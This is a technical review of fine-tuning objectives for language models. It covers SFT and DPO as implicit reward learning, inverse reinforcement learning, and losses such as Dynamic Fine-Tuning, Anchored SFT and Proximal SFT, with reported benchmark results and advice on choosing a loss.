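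The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the models had generated themselves. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has generally improved instruction following, so the displacement is probably often benign. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses become less likely on test data too.

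### Adding an SFT term

The obvious remedy, which several groups have proposed, is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response, weighted by $\lambda$. In the example above, moving from (−10, −10) to (−12, −20) lowers the DPO loss by 0.32 and raises the SFT loss by 2. With $\lambda$ above 0.16, the total loss would go up, so training would no longer favour that change. The SFT term adds an incentive to make the chosen response likely in absolute terms, which a single comparison doesn't provide.

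Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates more. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models also avoided the drop without any SFT term.

### Reading a reward off a fine-tuned model

Every policy has an implicit reward, including a model trained with SFT. For the earlier policy over A, B and C, with the model before SFT as the reference and $\beta = 1$, one SFT step on A gives implicit rewards of 1.51 for A, −0.17 for B and 0.22 for C. C has a positive reward, although nobody demonstrated it, because SFT lowered B's logit more than C's. If training continues, A's reward approaches $\log(1/0.01) = 4.6$ and the other two fall towards minus infinity. At convergence, the implicit reward of SFT on one demonstration is therefore the minus-infinity variant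 of the delta reward, up to a constant.

A reward fixed in advance, such as the delta reward or a checker for maths answers, can rank policies and show that one is bad. An implicit reward can't show that the policy it came from is bad, because that policy is optimal for it by construction. This holds even for a model trained on wrong answers. "SFT learns a reward" is therefore true in a sense that applies to any training method. A more informative claim would need a reason to expect the reward to reflect the demonstrator's aims.

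### SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts such an explanation. It takes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour optimal. In the maximum-entropy version, the expert doesn't always choose the best response but favours better ones. With a reference model, the assumption is that the demonstrator writes $y$ with probability

$$P_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}$$

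We then fit the reward to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. If we write the reward as the implicit reward of a policy $\pi_\theta$, the numerator becomes $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and the denominator becomes 1, so $P_r = \pi_\theta$. The fit is therefore exactly SFT for any $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ranking construction needed $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference because its judge compared only rewards, whereas here the demonstrator's choices also depend on its habits, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

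This route also works with several answers. If two demonstrations give A and one gives B, and the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, the fitted reward for A is $\beta\log 2$ higher than for B. The policy that maximises these rewards under the KL penalty gives A twice the probability of B, as SFT does. Maximising the averaged delta reward without a penalty instead led to always answering A.

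The equivalence is exact because the reward can be any function. Each reward (up to a constant per prompt) then corresponds to one distribution over responses, so fitting the reward is the same as fitting the distribution. Inverse RL is more useful when it restricts the reward to simple functions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses such a restriction to explain the advantage of online training.

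### The total-variation derivation

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a longer route. They start with a policy that should match the expert's distribution $\pi_E$ while staying close to the reference model. They measure the mismatch with an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. For whole responses, their theorem is

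$$\min_\pi\, D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[f^*(-r)\right] + \max_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)\Big\}$$

Here $f^*(t) = \max_u\{ut - f(u)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$, the function that defines the divergence. The theorem turns a search for a policy into a search for a reward, with an ordinary KL-penalised RL problem inside it. The optimal value of this inner problem is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$.

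Next they choose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and take its conjugate to be $f^*(t) = t$. The objective is then to maximise the expert's average reward minus $\beta\log Z_r$, and substituting the implicit reward turns this into $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ plus constants. They also assume that the initial policy is the best one for some initial reward. This holds if training starts from the reference model, because that model is the best policy for any constant reward.

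The choice of conjugate is a problem. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), which Wang and colleagues cite for their conjugates, lists $f^*(t) = t$ for total variation only when $t$ lies between −½ and ½. The conjugate is infinite above ½ and stays at −½ below −½, so rewards below −½ are impossible and raising a reward beyond ½ gains nothing. The useful gap in reward between the best and worst responses is therefore at most 1. But the gap in implicit reward grows without limit as SFT converges on one demonstration.

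With a single demonstration, we can check the result without any conjugates. If $\pi_E$ is a point mass on $y^*$, its total variation from the policy is $1 - \pi(y^*\mid x)$. Wang and colleagues' starting problem is then to minimise

$$1 - \pi(y^*\mid x) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the same problem as before, the delta reward with $R = 1$ and a KL penalty. For a demonstration with a reference probability of 0.01, the best policy gives it a probability of 0.996 if $\beta = 0.1$ and only 0.027 if $\beta = 1$. SFT raises it towards 1 in both cases. Ignoring the limits on the conjugate therefore changes the optimisation problem, and the derivation doesn't show that SFT follows from total variation.

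The conclusion also holds without total variation. If the conjugate were $t$ everywhere, the corresponding "divergence" would be zero for an exact match and infinite for anything else. Requiring an exact match leads to the maximum-entropy derivation above, which gives SFT in two lines.

### The learning-rate experiment

In Wang and colleagues' derivation, the reference model's log-probability is a constant in the final objective, so it has no effect on the gradient, and nothing keeps SFT close to the original model. They therefore propose a lower learning rate. They ran SFT on UltraChat-200K with a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, instead of the usual $2\times10^{-5}$, and then ran DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

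| Model and training | Usual SFT learning rate | Lower SFT learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT only | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama, SFT then SimPO | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| Mistral, SFT only | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 15.6% | 21.5% |

The largest gain, from 15.6% to 21.5%, is a relative improvement of 38%, although the paper's summary gives "up to 25%". The lower learning rate didn't help everywhere, and the Mistral model trained with SimPO dropped from 22.6% to 14.9% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The models trained at the usual rate were public checkpoints from an earlier project, so they may have differed in more than the learning rate. The results are useful for anyone who plans to run DPO after SFT, but they are weak evidence for the theory, since a lower learning rate should preserve more of the original model whether or not SFT learns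 a reward.

Wang and colleagues also used two other f-divergences to derive losses whose gradients do depend on the reference model. These losses mostly gave slightly worse results after SFT alone and better ones after DPO. For Mistral, the win rate after DPO rose from 21.5% to 23.1% with one loss and 23.6% with the other.

They also tried combining SFT and DPO, reasoning that both learn an implicit reward. Training on the two losses together gave poor results. When they alternated four rounds of SFT and DPO, each return to SFT undid most of the progress. The win rate fell from 8.1% to 4.6% after the second SFT round, from 11.9% to 4.8% after the third and from 13.3% to 5.1% after the fourth, and the last DPO round didn't restore the win rate. These results are compatible with the paper's claim that SFT and DPO work in the same space of policies and rewards. Every policy belongs to that space,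 so sharing it doesn't mean that the two methods change the policy in similar ways.

### Rewards for single tokens

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply inverse RL token by token. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text after adding it. In their framework, $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after choosing $a$, allowing for a bonus for entropy, and $V(s)$ is the corresponding value before choosing. With the bonus weighted by 1, these satisfy

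$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

Combining these equations gives $\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$. Summed over a response, all the values cancel except the first and last. The last is zero, so the log-likelihood of a demonstration equals its total reward minus $V$ at the start. The proof that SFT is a special case of IQ-Learn, an inverse-RL method, uses this cancellation.

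The proof requires that the method doesn't regularise the reward. A second theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires strong regularisation, so it doesn't cover SFT. SFT fixes a response's total reward, up to a constant for the prompt, but not how to divide it among the tokens, because we can choose $V$ freely for each partial text. A different choice moves reward from one token to another without changing the policy.

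To get usable token rewards, Li, Vu and colleagues drop $V$ and compare the fine-tuned model with a checkpoint from halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

A token gets a reward of 0.69 if its probability doubled in the second half of training, and −0.69 if it halved. In a worked maths problem where the researchers changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward while most other tokens' rewards hardly changed.

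They then trained the SFT models further with REINFORCE on these rewards. They used the same 100,000 prompts as for SFT, and each token's update depended on the rewards from that token onwards. GPT-4o compared the new models' outputs with those of the original SFT models on AlpacaEval, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Model | Token rewards | Same total, given at the end | Token rewards without the halfway checkpoint |
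|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability mattered most. Without it, every token's reward is zero or negative, so the model can raise its total reward by stopping early. Giving credit token by token helped Mistral much more than the other models.

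The gains don't follow from the equivalence between SFT and inverse RL. Suppose we maximise the new reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the halfway checkpoint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{half}}) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

The best policy is the SFT model, so RL would have nothing to improve. Li, Vu and colleagues could improve on the SFT model because they gave their KL penalty a weight of only 0.00001. In effect, they pushed the model further in the direction it had moved during the second half of SFT. This seems a good way to get more out of a set of demonstrations, but it optimises a different objective from the one that SFT solves.

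### When DPO and RLHF give different models

The DPO derivation assumes that the model being trained can represent the best policy for any reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF when policies and reward models are more limited, as they are in practice. It measures quality by the true reward minus the usual KL penalty, and at first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

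| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or neither |
| No | Yes | DPO, or neither |
| No | No | Neither if both models can express the same rewards, otherwise it depends on the task |

If only the policy model is too limited, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, which may not be the policy with the highest true reward. Online DPO, which draws fresh pairs during training, doesn't always fix this. But when the reward model and the policy model are both too limited and can express the same rewards, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

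Shi and colleagues argue that a policy's task is harder than that of a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token according to how good all the possible continuations are, weighted by how likely the reference model is to generate them. Even a very simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least about $d/n$. If $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and $n = 2{,}000$, and we ignore constant factors, these bounds are 0.13 and 0.5. But $d/n$ shrinks faster as $n$ grows. With 100,000 comparisons, the bounds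 are 0.019 and 0.01, so they no longer show that DPO is worse. The result therefore favours a separate reward model when comparisons are scarce relative to the number of features.

In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, the results matched the theory. RLHF did better than DPO with a perfect reward model and a policy whose first half was frozen, but worse with a fully trainable policy and a reward model in which only the last block and the output layer were trained. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of the safety or quality of responses, a separate reward model learned people's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, especially with few comparisons.

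## Choosing a training loss in the light of the derivation

The importance-weight identity has changed both how people describe training and how they train models. If SFT is a policy gradient with a distorted reward, correcting the reward should give a better loss. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several losses based on this reasoning, most of which need only demonstrations.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

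Wu and colleagues blame SFT's poor generalisation on the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, which rewards a copy of the demonstration most when the model finds it least likely. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by multiplying the loss by the same probability:

$$-\,\text{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right]\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, tells the software to treat the probability as a constant while differentiating.

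For whole responses, this loss has the gradient of the expected delta reward, so the weight on a long demonstration is practically zero. Wu and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the model's average score on five maths benchmarks hardly moved, from 15.92 to 15.75. They therefore weight each token separately. If $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstrated token after the demonstrated text before it, the DFT loss is

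$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \text{sg}[p_t]\,\log p_t$$

In code, this changes one line of SFT. Because $\nabla\log p_t = \nabla p_t/p_t$, the weight cancels the denominator:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \nabla_\theta\, p_t$$

DFT therefore maximises the sum of the token probabilities. Each $p_t$ is the expected reward in a one-token task, where the model is given the demonstrated text so far and samples one token, and the reward is 1 if that token matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. So DFT maximises a fixed delta reward, but only for single tokens in contexts taken from the demonstrations.

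Rewarding individual tokens instead of whole responses changes the best policy. In the earlier example, 60% of responses began with "The" and were split equally among three continuations, while the other 40% were a single response beginning with "It". A delta reward for whole responses favours the "It" response. DFT's best policy always begins with "The", because that is the more common first token, so it produces a response that makes up only 20% of the data. SFT would reproduce the frequencies of all four responses.

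The table shows how far one gradient step of size 1 raises the demonstrated token's logit, if each token has its own logit.

| Token's current probability | NLL: 1 − p | DFT: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Under the NLL, a token with probability 0.01 gets about ten times the update of a token with probability 0.9, but under DFT it gets about a ninth of the other token's update.

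### What DFT achieved

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. They ran each test 16 times, sampling at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and averaged the accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
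| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On some of the harder tests, SFT made models worse and DFT made them better. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on OlympiadBench was 15.88% before fine-tuning, 12.63% when fine-tuned with SFT, and 27.08% when fine-tuned with DFT instead.

DFT's advantage over SFT is much larger than the variation between runs. Li, He and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with LoRA adapters and three random seeds, and got averages of 15.4 for SFT and 32.3 for DFT, with standard deviations below 1. But the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. In experiments by Gan and colleagues, also on NuminaMath, DFT beat SFT by only 1 to 3 points on average.

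Results outside maths are mixed. In Wu and colleagues' coding experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval fell from 62.2% to 54.9% after SFT but rose to 67.7% after DFT. With other training data, Li, He and colleagues found that DFT did worse than SFT on code for two of three models. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had the larger gap of the two, averaged 39.7% before training, 45.7% after SFT and 40.0% after DFT.

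DFT also failed to teach facts on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability, which doesn't help when the model hasn't learned the fact.

### Why DFT helps if the gradient was never unbounded

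In September 2026, Li, He and colleagues objected to the rationale for DFT, pointing out that the weight $1/p$ cancels in expectation. The derivation showed that no logit update can exceed 1, so SFT did not have the exploding logit gradients that DFT was meant to fix.

Smaller updates don't explain the gains either. Wu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would barely change the updates. The main change must be in which tokens get the most weight.

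One explanation is that unlikely tokens in demonstrations are often noise. A solution contains many arbitrary choices, such as "thus" instead of "so", and SFT's gradient is largest on the ones the model would have made differently. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this by training with the NLL only on tokens with a probability of at least 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 32.0 on the maths benchmarks, compared with 17.0 when trained on all tokens and 32.8 with the loss $-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. They traced most of the damage from the NLL to the least likely 10% of tokens.

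Other results suggest that much of the gain comes from making the model more confident in what it already favours:

- Li, Qiu and colleagues also trained on only the 10% of tokens that the base model found most likely. This gave the best results of all, even though the model could already predict those tokens and had little to learn from them.
- Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions. These contain no foreign style to filter out, yet the average was 24.0 with the NLL and 35.4 with DFT. (GRPO reached 32.0.)
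- Li, He and colleagues froze an SFT adapter and trained small gates that control how strongly it acts on each token. The gates' only training goal was to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, without any reference to correct answers. The maths average rose from 15.5 to 37.8, more than DFT's 32.8. When they trained the same gates on the NLL, it reached only 16.2.

Extra confidence matters a great deal when a test samples at temperature 1.0. If each of 300 tokens has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the solution, only about 5% of solutions avoid one. If the chance falls to 0.2%, about 55% do. A model can therefore score much higher on such a test without learning any new mathematics. Comparing SFT and DFT under greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains without sampling noise.

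### Strong and weak base models

Li, Qiu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of $-\log p$ and $-p$, covering 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. They treat both losses as members of one family:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes $-\log p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as $-p$. The update to the demonstrated token's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The largest updates therefore go to tokens with a probability near 0.09 when $\alpha = 0.1$, near 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$, and near 0.91 when $\alpha = 10$.

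In experiments, the better loss depended on how well the base model already predicted the demonstrations. Before training, the average probability of a demonstrated token was about 0.8 on maths solutions (0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B), about 0.5 on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

| Task | Model | Before training | −log p | −p |
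|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Letter puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Training on the puzzles with $-p$ made Qwen2.5-7B worse at them. A score for how closely its answers resembled the right ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2, whereas training with $-\log p$ raised it to 82.5. The best $\alpha$ for the puzzles was 0.1, the smallest value tested, while maths accuracy rose until $\alpha$ reached about 1 and then stayed level.

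Maths and letter puzzles differ in many ways, so the contrast between them could have other explanations. But the pattern also held within a single domain. When Li, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the same general instructions, $-\log p$ performed better at 3 billion parameters and $-p$ performed better at 14 billion. In maths, the lead of $-p$ widened as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

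A small example shows why the choice of loss depends on the base model. Suppose the model gives its top token probability 0.90, the demonstrated token 0.01 and a third token 0.09. A step of size 1 on $-\log p$ lowers the top token to 0.77 and raises the demonstrated token to 0.057. The same step on $-p$ leaves them almost unchanged, at 0.899 and 0.0102. If the top token was right and the demonstrated token was an arbitrary variant or an error, the $-\log p$ step has made the model worse. If the demonstrated token was right, the $-p$ step has taught the model almost nothing. Preserving the top token's probability is usually worthwhile when the base model is strong, but not when it is weak.

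Li, Qiu and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines. They measure quality by the chance that a token drawn from the model matches the true next token, which may differ from the demonstrated one. If the model's predictions are uniform, training on $-\log p$ initially improves quality at least as fast as training on $-p$. The order reverses if the true and demonstrated tokens together have at least 0.55 of the model's probability in at least 70% of cases. The theorem covers only the first instant of training in a simplified setting, so the experiments are better evidence.

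They also compared the average probability of the demonstrated tokens after training. For the puzzles, $-\log p$ gave a higher average than $-p$, even though $-p$ optimises that average directly. This resembles how REINFORCE stalled on ImageNet when the network started from scratch. For a weak model, the logarithm can be useful even when the only goal is a high average probability.

### Importance weights and anchors

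Qin and Springenberg's own proposal, importance-weighted SFT, comes from the lower bound on expected reward, which loosens as the policy moves away from the source of the demonstrations, $\mu$. Zhu, Su and colleagues write the general remedy with an auxiliary distribution $q$, which gives the loss

$$-\frac{q(y^*\mid x)}{\mu(y^*\mid x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

If $q$ follows the policy during training, the lower bound on expected reward stays close to the true value. For a demonstration whose probability was 0.01 under the source and is now 0.5 under the policy, the original bound is only 0.049. With $q = 0.4$, the bound is 0.49, including the constants that the loss leaves out. The demonstration's weight is then 40, so a few demonstrations can dominate training. If $q$ equals the current policy and the source always produces the same response, the loss is the whole-response version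 of DFT.

Wu and colleagues ran importance-weighted SFT on their maths data for one epoch. It scored higher than DFT for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.60 against 37.15), slightly lower than DFT for the 1.5B model (30.28 against 31.58), and lower than plain SFT for LLaMA-3.2-3B (2.26 against 3.24). The method also needs a second model to compute the weights.

Zhu, Su and colleagues see a different weakness in DFT. A token's weight is its own probability, so likely tokens gain weight as they become more likely, and training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data while the model drifts away from its starting point. Their Anchored SFT adds a penalty for drift:

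$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

They tested it on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on maths with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task and number of examples | Before training | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 31.38 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.38 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
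| Maths, 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 16.79 | 27.77 | 28.75 |
| Maths, 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.04 | 30.50 |

Training with DFT on 10,000 medical examples left the model worse than it started, but adding the anchor penalty to DFT produced the largest gain in the medical tests. Adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary SFT didn't help in those tests, so the benefit comes from combining the penalty with DFT. The anchor mattered less in maths, where plain DFT scored slightly higher with 30,000 examples (27.66, against 27.18 with the anchor).

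The theory behind Anchored SFT is less convincing than these results. Zhu, Su and colleagues prove that DFT gives a "strictly tighter" lower bound on expected reward than SFT, but they again leave out the constants, so both bounds hold trivially. A bound of −0.2 is tighter than one of −2.4, but neither guarantees any reward.

*LP-SFT* (2026) points out that the anchor's penalty also holds back the demonstrated token and requires running a frozen copy of the base model throughout training. For a token that has its own logit and starts at probability 0.01, DFT's push and the anchor's pull balance at probability 0.95, so the model would never become fully certain of it. *LP-SFT* leaves the demonstrated token out of its comparison with the base model and uses that model's stored predictions to preserve only the relative probabilities of the alternatives.

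### Limiting each step

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a safeguard from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. For each demonstrated token, their method maximises

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x, y^*_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^*_t\mid x, y^*_{<t})},\; 1+\epsilon\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model and $\epsilon$ is 0.28 in their main experiments. Once a token is 28% more likely than it was under that copy, it contributes no further gradient until the copy is updated. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.0128 at first, and would need 16 such rounds to reach 0.5.

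Unlike DFT, Proximal SFT initially gives unlikely tokens the same weight as SFT does, because immediately after each update of the copy, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is exactly the SFT gradient. The method then limits how far a token's probability can move in one round.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained two instruction-following models on long maths solutions, then tested them on six maths benchmarks and seven tests of other abilities.

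| Model and test | Before training | SFT | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths | 37.98 | 47.99 | 46.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other abilities | 59.85 | 57.90 | 61.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, maths | 20.11 | 36.80 | 35.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, other abilities | 52.70 | 50.49 | 59.25 |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower than SFT in maths but kept other abilities much better. Much of that advantage came from IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. Llama's IFEval score fell from 78.1 to 33.5 after SFT, but only to 69.8 after Proximal SFT. Without IFEval, Proximal SFT's lead over SFT on the non-maths tests is 4.2 points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen.

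The models trained with Proximal SFT also kept more varied predictions, which left more for later RL to explore. After further training with an RL method similar to GRPO, they led by about one point in maths. On the other abilities, they led by 4.2 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama. Starting with a short phase of ordinary SFT raised the maths scores slightly above SFT's but removed most of the advantage on IFEval.

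### Weighting demonstrations by the model's success rate

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* keeps the NLL but multiplies the whole loss for each demonstration by one minus the model's current success rate on that problem. To estimate the rate, the model answers each problem twice and a checker marks the answers. The weight is 1 if both answers are wrong, 0.5 if one is correct, and 0 if both are correct.

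DFT reduces the weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while self-weighting reduces the weight on problems the model can already solve. The methods don't conflict, because one weights the tokens within a solution and the other weights whole problems. A model may fail a problem because of one missing step and still predict most of the demonstrated solution well.

After training on 10,000 multiple-choice problems with solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 79.0% on MATH-500 with the method and 76.4% with SFT. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, it scored 32.3% with the method and 27.3% with SFT. On each of two AIME competitions, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 26.7% to 36.7%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. In a test on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, random weights with the same average did worse than the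 method's own weights, so smaller updates alone don't explain the gain there.

The method depends on a reliable checker. The model also stops learning once it solves most of the training problems, even if the demonstrations contain better solutions. The 0.6B model scored 24.2% on MATH-500 with this method, the same as with SFT, and 36.2% using GRPO with eight attempts per problem.

### The losses on the same maths data

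Most of these results come from the people who proposed each method. Gan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, compared several of these methods by training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. The table shows each method's average score over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
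| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 40.4 |

Anchored SFT was the best of the four losses for one model and the worst for the other two. Both SFT (34.4) and Anchored SFT (34.0) lowered LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from its original 36.0. These differences are small, so a loss's ranking on one model is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

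### Which loss to use

The most useful measurement is the average probability that the model gives to the demonstrated tokens before training, which takes one pass over the data. Li, Qiu and colleagues' results suggest using $-p$, or the NLL without the least likely tokens, when this average is around 0.8, and $-\log p$ when it is close to zero. When it is around 0.5, the choice of loss matters little, and they suggest improving the data instead.

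The average token probability can mislead when only a few tokens contain the important information. Suppose a 20-token sentence states a fact new to the model. If the token that states the fact has probability 0.001 and the other 19 have probability 0.9, the average is 0.855, which suggests using $-p$ as the loss. But the update to the fact token's logit would be 0.001 with $-p$ and 0.999 with $-\log p$. For facts, names and unfamiliar formats, the probabilities of the tokens that express them are a better guide than the average.

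| Situation | Loss to try first | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model already predicts the solutions well but makes slips | $-p$ (DFT), or the NLL without unlikely tokens | The tokens that carry the content stay unlikely, or the gain disappears under greedy decoding |
| New facts, a new format or a language the model hardly knows | $-\log p$ | Scores fall on tests that the model used to do well on |
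| Several good answers, and variety matters | $-\log p$, with several answers per prompt | Repeated samples become nearly identical |
| A specialised dataset on which DFT drifts | Anchored SFT | The demonstrated tokens stop gaining probability too early |
| Other abilities must survive, or RL comes next | Proximal SFT | The score on the new task lags behind SFT |
| A reliable checker and many unsolved problems | Self-weighting, or RL if the model sometimes succeeds | Most weights fall to zero early in training |

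Two checks apply to every row. One is to compare the trained model with both the original model and an SFT model, because several of the losses above beat SFT in cases where SFT did harm. The other is to test both a single answer and many sampled answers, because a loss that only makes the model more confident can raise the score for one sample while lowering the chance that any of 100 samples is right.

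A small trial with both $-\log p$ and $-p$ takes little compute, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of training on long written-out reasoning, uses both losses throughout. The amount of data matters, though. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in controlled synthetic tasks that DFT did better than SFT when the examples were too hard for the size of the dataset, but had trouble fitting very complex data. A trial on 1,000 examples may therefore favour DFT when a full run on 100,000 would favour SFT.

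If SFT and DFT both leave the model worse than before, the data are more likely to be the cause than the loss. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) found that training on solutions with high reward scores could harm small models' mathematical reasoning, and that replacing SFT with DFT didn't remove the harm. DFT reweights the tokens of a demonstration, so it can't supply a solution that suits the model better. If the model sometimes succeeds, sampling its own solutions and keeping the correct ones can provide better-suited data.
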